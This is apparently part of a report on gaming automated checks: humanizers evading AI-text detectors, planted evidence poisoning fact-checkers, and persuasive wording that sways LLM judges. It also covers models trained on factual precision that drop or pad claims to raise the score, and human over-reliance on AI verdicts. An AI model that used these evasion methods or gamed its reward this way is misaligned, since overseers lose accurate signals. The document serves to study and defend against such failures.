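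Humanizers also change or drop facts. Twenty of the 33 texts contained a number, a name or a phrase in quotation marks that a program could look for in the rewrite. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these items in 35% to 65% of the 20 texts. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were sample lines or terms rather than anyone's actual words. Counting only numbers and names, 10 of the 11 tools still changed or dropped at least one in at least a fifth of the texts. WriteHuman, the tool whose output looked most human to the detectors, changed or dropped 13 of 56 numbers and 8 of 23 names.

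Ordinary paraphrasing hides machine text less well than it used to. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine public detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. DIPPER, a paraphraser from 2023, reduced the share of machine texts that the detector Binoculars caught from 74% to 68%. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced it to 30%, because unlikely synonyms make a text less predictable. Synonym replacement had much less effect on two trained classifiers, but they caught only about a quarter of the unaltered machine texts.

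*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that a light rewrite by a small language model never made ChatGPT's text harder to detect, probably because the second model added its own patterns. A second, heavier rewrite cut one classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%. Rewriting models trained specifically to evade detection are much more effective. Shill and Nandi cite one from 2026 that cut detection to an average of 0.1% of machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. Asking a chatbot to imitate an author is less effective than using these models. In Epoch AI's test, it raised the miss rates of Pangram and GPTZero to about 10%.

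Some alterations, such as hidden characters, change what the software processes but are invisible to a reader. Shill and Nandi found that adding these characters to machine texts seemed to improve a simple detector based on word probability, raising its AUROC from 0.75 to nearly 1. When they added the same characters to the human texts, the detector flagged 98% of those as machine-written, and its AUROC fell to 0.58. It was reacting to the characters, which formatting can also introduce into an honest writer's document. Removing them brought the false positive rate back to 1%. Detectors should remove hidden characters from every text before scoring it, but no cleaning step can recover words that someone has replaced with synonyms.

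### Retraining the detectors

Vendors respond by training their detectors on humanized text. Pangram reported in January 2025 that retraining had raised the share of such text it caught from 73% to 94%, compared with 35% for GPTZero and 30% for Binoculars on the same test. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a harder trial, in which researchers used the detector's own scores to train a humanizer. The detector still caught 93% of the 2,000 texts at its default threshold, apparently because the humanizer's underlying language model left traces that training did not remove.

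These results were encouraging but not conclusive. Pangram had announced that version 3.2 was better at detecting humanized text, yet that version missed nearly everything in the test by Karr and colleagues. The company has since retrained its detector again. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026), Pangram 4 catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers in the company's own benchmark. Version 3.2's failure in an independent test isn't direct evidence about version 4, but it is a good reason to want an independent test of version 4 on humanizers that Pangram didn't choose.

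Turnitin added paraphrase detection in July 2024 and humanizer detection in August 2025 (Plagiarism Today, *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature*, 2025). The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) told staff to resubmit any essay scored before 27 August 2025 if they wanted the new check to apply. An unchanged essay can therefore score low in July 2025 and high in September. An overseer who keeps a score should also record its date and the detector's version.

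### Planting evidence and rewording claims

A fact-checker can read its sources correctly and still reach a false verdict if someone has planted the sources. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) measured one form of this in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*. They had a language model write five fluent but misleading sentences for every claim in a checker's training data. For the true claim that Amazon had asked the public to help fund sick leave, one sentence referred to internal audits that had found no such campaign.

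The planted sentences made up only 3.1% of the evidence in one collection and 7.4% in the other, but they filled up to 35% of the search results because each closely matched a claim. The checker's F1 score fell by up to 47%, from 0.28 to 0.15, on a collection with six truth ratings, and by up to 15% on a collection with three. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the checker was a small classifier that performed poorly even on clean evidence.

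The researchers planted false sentences only in the training evidence and kept the test evidence clean. The experiment therefore measures the harm from training a checker on bad evidence, rather than the harm when a checker trained on clean evidence finds a planted page in a live search.

Qazi and colleagues cite an attack on question answering with GPT-4 in which five false passages per question produced the attacker's answer 90% to 99% of the time. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that a checker's accuracy falls further as it receives more false evidence. It also describes an attack on two advanced checkers that plan their own searches. The attack splits a claim into parts, as the checkers do, and uses the reasons they give for their verdicts to decide what evidence to fabricate. This is a problem for overseers, because they need those reasons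 to judge whether a verdict is sound.

Someone who can't alter the evidence can try to change the score by rewording the claim. Checkers that respond more to wording than to evidence are especially vulnerable, like the classifier that did best on climate posts without seeing any sources. An overseer can test for this by submitting several paraphrases of a claim and comparing the verdicts.

Careful rewording can also get a misleading claim past a checker that works perfectly. Suppose a tool rejects a supplement seller's claim that a pill cures insomnia. The seller then writes that many customers report sleeping better, which a page of reviews supports. The tool is right to accept the new claim, but many readers will still take it to mean that the pill cures insomnia.

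### Persuasive text and model judges

The wording of a text can influence the grade a language model gives it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested this by adding persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their substance. It used seven persuasion strategies, and every judge model tested was vulnerable. In head-to-head comparisons, the added language could make a judge choose a flawed solution over one it had correctly preferred. Combining strategies strengthened the effect.

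*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested ten judge models and found no model family that was consistently robust. In one example, a tiny change to the text raised the score from 9.3 to 10.0. Robustness also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions, so a result for a model may not carry over to a product that uses different instructions. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate.

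Pipelines that split an answer into claims have some protection, because this removes most of the persuasive wording before the verdict. But the verdict still depends on evidence from unknown sources, and an attacker can plant a page full of persuasive wording.

A judge may also reverse its verdict when someone argues with it. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a way to test this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After the model picks the better of two answers, the researchers express doubt, say that experts disagree, or argue for one of the answers. In one version of the test, they always argue against the model's choice, and in another, they choose which answer to back regardless of what the model picked. Comparing the two versions helps show whether the judge gives way to any challenge or moves towards whichever answer the challenger backs. Neither kind of reversal gives an overseer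 who has argued a chatbot out of its verdict new evidence about the claim.

### When the score becomes the training target

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score is factual precision, saying less can be the easiest way to raise it. Suppose a model knows four facts about Mary I for certain and has an even chance of being right on each of six other claims. In the table, *F* is the expected number of supported claims and *T* is the total number of claims.

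| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | F ÷ (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain fact | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Four certain facts | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Four certain facts, six doubtful ones | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.64 |
| Four certain facts, 20 true ones about Tudor England | 24 of 24 | 100% | 0.96 |

Dropping the six doubtful claims raises precision from 70% to 100% without improving the model itself, and the reader loses three true claims along with the three false ones.

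Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a reward designed to prevent this:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with each extra supported claim adding less than the one before. *R* is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The researchers tried several combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

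| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

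Rewarding precision alone did not make these answers less detailed. The 1 added to the denominator of the reward, F ÷ (T + 1), may be part of the reason, because it gives an answer with one certain fact a lower reward than an answer with four. Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current reward. Answers did lose detail under a simpler method, in which the researchers trained the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

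The precision-only reward made answers less relevant, and adding a reward for detail made them less relevant still. The model padded its answers with true but general statements, like the facts about Tudor England in the first table. Training with the combined reward produced the highest precision and the second-lowest number of unsupported claims, yet the judge preferred the untrained model's answers nearly two times in three. Someone looking only at the factuality figures would have chosen the model trained with the combined reward as the best.

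The relevance term largely fixed the problem, and Chen and colleagues' main model uses it with no weight on detail. Its precision was 23.1 points above the untrained model's. That gain is hard to interpret because VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final measurement. For training, the researchers used a faster version with different language models, which gives some protection against learning to exploit errors specific to one checker. But both versions follow the same procedure, and no person checked the results. Since "unsupported" often means only that the search was inconclusive, the model may partly have learned to choose facts that are easy to find.

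Public benchmarks for detectors are also open to manipulation. In their documentation for Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues warn against trusting a benchmark as a current measure after its release, because developers can easily train on it.

### Which defences help

Combining signals helps if they fail in different ways. Qazi and colleagues built a filter for planted evidence that compares each retrieved sentence with the others in meaning and vocabulary, then discards the half that fit in least. It caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences, compared with 57% to 78% when it used meaning alone. Using vocabulary alone was harmful because it mostly removed genuine evidence. On the collection with six ratings, the filter recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance. An earlier defence, with a reported detection rate of 94% against cruder attacks, caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences.

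The filter depends on most of the evidence being genuine. Suppose a search returns seven genuine sentences and three planted ones, with a similarity of 0.8 between sentences on the same side and 0.5 between sentences on opposite sides. The genuine sentences then have an average similarity to the rest of 0.70 and the planted ones 0.57, so the planted ones look suspicious. With seven planted sentences and three genuine ones, the averages swap, and the filter would discard the genuine sentences. It could also discard a lone correction to a widely repeated error.

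A second detector adds little if the same manipulation defeats both. On the older abstracts, the rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.72 to 0.10 after humanizing, and both missed nearly all the machine text. A different kind of tool can do better. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, to judge who had produced each text. Jev separated human originals from the output of an open humanizer with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 for four conventional detectors. But at a threshold of 0.5, it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the originals, it caught 57% of the humanized texts.

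Restricting a checker to a short list of sources keeps out pages that someone recently published to influence it. The health charity, for example, could accept evidence only from a few national health services. But the checker will then mark more true claims as unsupported, as happened when Amatya and colleagues replaced web results with Wikipedia articles. Trusted sources can also be manipulated. Qazi and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker could get false content into widely used copies of Wikipedia for under $60.

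Keeping a checker secret makes it harder to optimise against, but anyone who can submit texts and see the scores can still learn how to manipulate them by trial and error. Changing the checker regularly limits what they learn, but it also makes scores from different months hard to compare. Even a small bug fix to Pangram 3.3 in May 2026 could change up to 3% of its verdicts. An organisation can keep a fixed, unpublished set of texts with known answers and rerun the checker on them after every update, so that any change in the results reflects the checker.

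### Noticing that a score has been gamed

The clearest warning sign is a score that rises while accuracy in human spot checks does not. Suppose the charity's supplier updates its chatbot, and the average support score of its leaflets rises from 80% to 92%. Without seeing the scores, a doctor checks 200 randomly chosen claims from before the update and 200 from after, and finds 156 (78%) and 158 (79%) correct. The margin of error on that one-point change is about eight points, so a real improvement of 12 points is unlikely. The charity should find out what else changed, such as the sources the checker uses or the way the chatbot words its claims.

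Checking claims one at a time would not expose a chatbot that has learned to say less, because the claims it still makes are more accurate. The doctor should also read some whole answers, note whether they answer the question, and count the useful facts in them. If precision rises while that count falls, the chatbot may be leaving out difficult material. If the count rises but more of the facts are irrelevant to the question, it may be padding its answers.

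A sudden drop in the number of texts an AI detector flags can mean that fewer people are using chatbots or that more are disguising the output. It suggests disguise if another detector's flags don't drop too, or if two detectors that used to rank texts similarly no longer agree. Neither sign identifies who disguised chatbot text, since honest writers also rework their prose to avoid flags. To test a fact-checking verdict, the overseer can remove the most influential source and run the check again. If the verdict flips, and the source is new or repeats the wording of several other new pages, someone should look for the original document before relying on the score.

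## What people do when they are shown a score

In the example of 100 sentences, the editor did better with the tool's flags than without them, but also made some new mistakes by following the tool. An experiment can reveal such losses only if it randomly assigns people to work with or without the tool and compares their results separately for the items the tool got right and those it got wrong. When the results are combined, a large gain on the many items the tool got right can hide harm on the few it got wrong.

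### Separating help from harm

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this design with 80 paid online workers, who each judged 20 claims. Half of the claims were true. They came from a dataset whose writers had used Wikipedia to devise statements meant to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group of workers saw only the claims, another also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a third saw each claim with a short explanation in which ChatGPT used those same passages to give a verdict and its reasons. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time.

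| What people saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

On average, people judged claims as accurately with ChatGPT's explanations as with the passages, and they needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were less accurate than people who had no help. Many wrote afterwards that the explanations looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

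Whether a tool helps on average depends on how often it is right. If *a* is the share of items it gets right, then

average effect = a × gain when right − (1 − a) × loss when wrong

Compared with no help, the explanations raised people's accuracy by 26 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was wrong, so they help overall if ChatGPT is right more than 35% of the time. Compared with the passages, they raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong, so ChatGPT would have to be right more than 70% of the time for the explanations to help more than the passages.

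These break-even points are rough. Each group had only 16 people, so the 14-point loss has a margin of error of about 17 points. The 19-point gap between explanations and passages is slightly more certain. The formula also assumes that people would read a better tool's explanations the same way, but they might well stop checking a tool that is nearly always right.

### Catching falsehoods without helping readers

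A tool can also identify most falsehoods without helping readers tell true from false. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and half favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Both sets of participants were divided into the same four groups: one saw only the headlines, one saw ChatGPT 3.5's assessment under each headline, one could click to reveal that assessment, and one saw fact-checks written by people.

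The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. ChatGPT correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines, but people who always saw its assessments had 4.5 points less discernment than those who saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points.

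| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

ChatGPT recognised only three of the 20 true headlines, so it gave people little reason to believe true news. The human fact-checks helped mainly with true headlines, raising belief in them by almost 16 points and leaving belief in false ones largely unchanged. ChatGPT judged only 21 of all 40 headlines correctly, so its 90% success rate on false headlines was a poor guide to its value.

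The last row suggests that readers don't treat "unsure" as neutral. After seeing the tool reject many headlines, people may have taken "unsure" as a mild endorsement. The assessments also made people about 10 points more willing to share the false headlines marked "unsure", roughly the same increase as for true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled correctly. But only two false headlines got an "unsure" verdict and only four true ones got a "false" verdict, so other headlines could produce quite different effects.

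In the comparison with human fact-checks, participants knew when an assessment came from ChatGPT, but those who read human fact-checks were told only that they would see fact-checking information. Some of the gap may therefore reflect attitudes to AI, although the difference in accuracy probably explains most of it.

Both experiments used versions of ChatGPT that are now very old. A current model with search would recognise many more true headlines, and people using it would probably benefit more on average. The results are still useful for understanding how people responded when the tool was wrong or unsure, and newer experiments have examined this with other models.

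### Explanations and the evidence behind them

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) confirmed that explanations can make people miss errors. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the details wrong. A third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the detail, and the rest read an explanation written by a language model.

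| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them. Out of 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people shown explanations accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. If they accepted *C* correct answers and *W* wrong ones, then C + W = 86.5 and C + (30 − W) = 80.8, so they accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong answers.

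The explanations led to over-reliance, while the paragraphs led to some under-reliance, with people rejecting about one correct answer in six. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so reporting only overall accuracy would have made the explanations look like a harmless way to save time.

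The better choice depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With explanations they would miss 30 errors and reject 18 sound answers, while with paragraphs they would miss 10 and reject about 150. A firm tidying a list of product descriptions might prefer the explanations, but the editor of the head-injury leaflet should prefer the paragraphs, which would let through 20 fewer errors.

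The experiment's design probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model still sometimes disagreed with a wrong answer. A checker free to disagree would probably have misled fewer people, though people would still have to notice when its reasoning was bad.

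Accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. The three groups were about equally accurate on simple details, such as a location, but people with the full article did better than people with explanations on lists and summaries. A few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary, and readers who find checking hard may be more willing to accept a fluent explanation.

Explanations seem to do less harm when the evidence is easy to access. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from a small language model. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether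 to use the model's verdict or do more research.

The 208 participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when given an explanation of the verdict, 32% when given an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when given no explanation. All but three participants opened at least one document, but the explanations reduced reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them.

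This is good evidence that an explanation needn't cause over-reliance, but it doesn't show that the tool improved anyone's judgement, because every participant saw the AI's verdict. Participants also lost nothing by choosing more research, so an editor with a deadline might accept more of the wrong verdicts than they did.

Results from two further groups in the experiment by Si and colleagues support the same conclusion. One group saw the passages together with the explanation, and the other saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Both methods reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. Asking a model to argue both sides can also produce nonsense. In its case against the Neptune claim, ChatGPT wrote that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted the statement that it has more than 13. A reader in a hurry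 may miss such an error and not know which of the two confident explanations to believe.

An overseer should see the relevant passage on the same screen as the verdict, and use any explanation as a guide to reading that passage.

### Who checks and who does not

In ordinary use, people can search for evidence, but they differ greatly in whether they do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answers were right half the time. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

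Most participants either visited ordinary websites for all six questions (82 people) or never visited one (63 people). Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and one participant said they used ChatGPT throughout the day and trusted it "kind of blindly". In the experiment on headlines, the group that could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments split in a similar way. About half opened nearly all of them, and the others opened seven or eight out of 40.

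For an organisation that relies on people to check AI answers, having half the staff check everything and half check nothing is more worrying than having everyone check half of the answers. With the split, some customers get no protection. If everyone checked half, a second person looking at the same answers would catch many of the errors the first one missed. A manager could detect the split by logging who opens the sources, as Yazan and colleagues did.

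Checking didn't reliably help either. People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, though those who generally consulted more AI sources were. This is probably partly because the researchers picked questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The intended answer is 2009. The chatbot's answer was 2000, and many pages point to an Estonian law from that year, so a quick search could easily have seemed to support the chatbot.

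People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate, but when the same person consulted more AI sources than usual on a question, they were no more likely to get it right. The link between people therefore doesn't prove that a second chatbot improves accuracy. People who like to compare AI tools may be more careful, or better at this kind of question.

The chatbot's tone also affected how often people agreed with it. Half of the participants used a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. It gave the same answers as the neutral version, but people had about twice the odds of agreeing with it when it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters particularly for wrong answers, but the evidence for that is weak because the estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. A simpler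 reading is that people agree more with a friendly chatbot whether or not it is right.

### Percentages, labels and confident wording

A percentage appears to contain more information than a true-or-false label, but it is less clear whether people use it. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, showed each of 537 Americans one social media post about health. Participants rated the post from −10 (certainly false) to +10 (certainly true), saw an AI assistant's assessment, and rated it again. Some saw a plain label, and others saw a pie chart of probabilities, such as 70% that the claim was true and 30% that it was false.

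People moved towards the assistant's view by an average of 3.4 points when it judged a post false and 1.8 when it judged one true. The percentages didn't significantly change how far people moved, but did make them feel better informed and more willing to use the assistant again. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect on opinion, because a separate test of whether the two formats were equivalent was inconclusive.

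The size of the percentage also seemed to matter little. For false posts, the displayed chance of truth ranged from 5% to 40% but did not predict how much people changed their minds. For true posts, higher percentages went with slightly larger changes. This analysis is hard to interpret because the reported sample sizes suggest it included people who had seen only a label. If many readers do treat both 60% and 95% as simply "true", they lose part of the benefit of a calibrated score.

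The researchers had picked the percentages at random within each range, so readers gained nothing by paying attention to them. The researchers also describe the chart as showing the proportion of evidence on each side, but the same number was presented as a probability in the text beside it. The editor with the 82% faced this ambiguity. Since the assistant was always right about which posts were true, the experiment can't show how the percentages affect over-reliance.

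Warren and colleagues showed people an AI's verdicts on eight claims, each with a stated certainty. People used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 47% of the time when it was lower. This was a sensible response, but the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. For these claims, the number therefore gave no information about whether a verdict was right. One verdict of "false" had a certainty of 31%. If that were a probability, "true" would be more likely, but the figure was derived from how spread out the model's predictions were, which few participants could have known.

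An AI can also express confidence in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how people respond to such wording. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. All of them also did the task in English. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answer exam questions and state in words how sure it was.

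| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row is the product of the first two. It is better for comparing languages than for predicting actual mistakes, because the reliance figures come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions. It also assumes that readers rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, but someone who saw the whole answer might recognise some of the errors.

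The Japanese results show that a hedge can affect readers differently once it is translated. GPT-4o used weak wording, such as "maybe", in 59% of its Japanese answers, far more often than in English. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it signals little real doubt. A company that tests its warnings only on English speakers could easily misjudge their effect in other languages.

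Leaving out expressions of confidence doesn't solve the problem. According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one with words such as "definitely". Chatbots rarely say how sure they are unless someone asks, so their default reply is one of the most persuasive forms an answer can take, whatever the model's accuracy.

In a long answer, deciding what to check first may matter more than how a score looks. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects the doubtful parts of an answer, ranks them, and adds context and possible next steps to each. In a small test, 18 people used both this program and a simpler display of confidence cues. They checked answers more efficiently with the program and reported a lower workload. The program addresses a difficulty that came up in preliminary interviews with 12 daily chatbot users,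 who often struggled to say which part of a text they doubted. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to distrust the whole answer instead of particular statements.

### Trust and accuracy

Many studies of score displays ask people how much they trust a system, which is much easier than testing whether the scores improve their judgment. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an AI's answer about the films Beyoncé had starred in. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it called an Austin Powers comedy a documentary. The correct source text appeared beside the answer.

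Participants first saw the answer without any markings, then with six displays of its fact-checking scores. The displays coloured all the text from red to green, coloured only the low-scoring parts, or printed the scores as numbers. Each of these came in two versions, one scoring single words and the other whole phrases. Average trust in the AI rose from 2.6 on a seven-point scale to between 3.2 and 3.6, depending on the display. The answer felt easier to check with three of the four coloured displays, but not significantly easier with either of the numeric ones.

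Two other displays linked the answer to the source, one with reference numbers and one with highlighting. They also raised trust, to 3.4 and 3.2. But people found the answer harder to check with these displays than with no markings, and some felt overwhelmed or distracted. A vendor that measured only trust would have missed these problems.

The added trust may have been reasonable, because the researchers wrote the scores by hand and the red parts really were wrong. An AI that marks its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. A real fact-checking score will miss some errors, and a false sentence marked green could be worse than an unmarked one. The study doesn't show how often that would mislead people, because participants didn't have to judge individual statements. They also always saw the plain answer first, so some of the change may have come from growing familiarity with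 the task.

Do and colleagues suggest that the scores brought people's trust closer to what the answer deserved. Trust rose among the 87 participants who had rated the answer's accuracy in the middle of the scale or lower, and fell among the 17 who had rated it higher. But people who give an extreme rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one later, so part of this pattern would probably have appeared without the scores.

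In studies that measured both trust and accuracy, the two could move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read explanations rated their trust in the AI's answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article, and they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers. They trusted the explanations no more than the other group trusted the article, so asking only about the explanations would not have revealed the problem. Asking people how confident they were would not have revealed it either, because self-rated confidence was almost identical in all three groups.

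Trust can also have no average effect because its benefits and harms cancel out. Among the chatbot users that Yazan and colleagues studied, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 70% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was right, and about 30% lower odds when it was wrong. Trust had no significant effect on accuracy over all the questions, half of which the chatbot got wrong. With a more accurate chatbot, more trusting people would have been more accurate than less trusting ones.

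An organisation testing a score display should plant errors and compare how many of them people catch with and without the display. It should also count the sound items people reject, because a display that makes them suspicious of everything will lead them to catch more errors. Asking about trust afterwards can help explain the results, but it can't replace these counts.

### Showing a detector's score to a teacher

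All of these experiments concern statements of fact. None showed a teacher or a peer reviewer an AI-text detector's score and measured whether it helped them tell who had written a text. Detectors' error rates are therefore much better documented here than how their scores affect the people who act on them.

The same design would work for teachers using AI-writing detectors. Researchers could collect essays of known origin, show the detector's score to a random half of the teachers, and compare the two halves separately on essays the detector judged correctly and essays it got wrong. But good detectors rarely flag human writing. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, a teacher who marks 20 human essays has only about a 10% chance of seeing a false flag. Researchers could add many false flags to each pile, but teachers might notice and start to ignore the detector, which would make it look safer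 than it is. It would be better to recruit several hundred teachers and give each of them one wrongly flagged essay among many correctly judged ones.

Teachers may not respond to these scores as people respond to fact-checks. Someone who doubts a verdict on Neptune's moons can read a passage that settles the matter, and easy access to such passages seemed to protect people from wrong verdicts. No passage in an essay proves who wrote it. The nearest equivalents are earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation with the student, all of which take more effort than opening a source. A good experiment would give some teachers that material along with the score, to test whether it helps them reject the score when it wrongly flags an essay.

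## Deciding which cases go to a person and what that person sees

An overseer who reviews every verdict from a good automated checker spends most of their time on cases the checker already got right, and may abandon some of their own correct judgements because the display is persuasive. An organisation can instead use confidence-based routing, which accepts the checker's verdict when its confidence is high and sends the other cases to people. This improves accuracy only if people judge those cases better than the checker does. The organisation also has to decide how much of the checker's work to show the people reviewing them.

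### Routing 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the reference.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict became its confidence. Since only two verdicts were possible, confidence ranged from 50% to 100%.

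The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In the first wave of the study, 475 online workers judged the same sentences without its help. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on sentences where the AI was less confident, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

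| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | People's majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or less | 280 | 169 (60.5%) | 200 (71.3%) |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 1,513 (92%) | 1,346 (82%) |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 (87.7%) | 1,546 (80.6%) |

If people decide the 280 sentences and the AI decides the rest, 1,513 + 200 = 1,713 verdicts are right, or 89.3%. The improvement over the AI alone is

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

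Here that is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. Sending everything to people would have lowered accuracy by 7 points.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. A later set of human ratings also produced a gain at 62%, so the first result didn't depend on one batch of raters. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same both times.

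Routing also leaves many errors where no person will find them. Of the AI's 236 mistakes, 125 were on sentences above the cut-off.

### Ten ways of showing a case

In the second wave, the researchers divided the raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and varied what each group saw. One group had no help. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate" between two full AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

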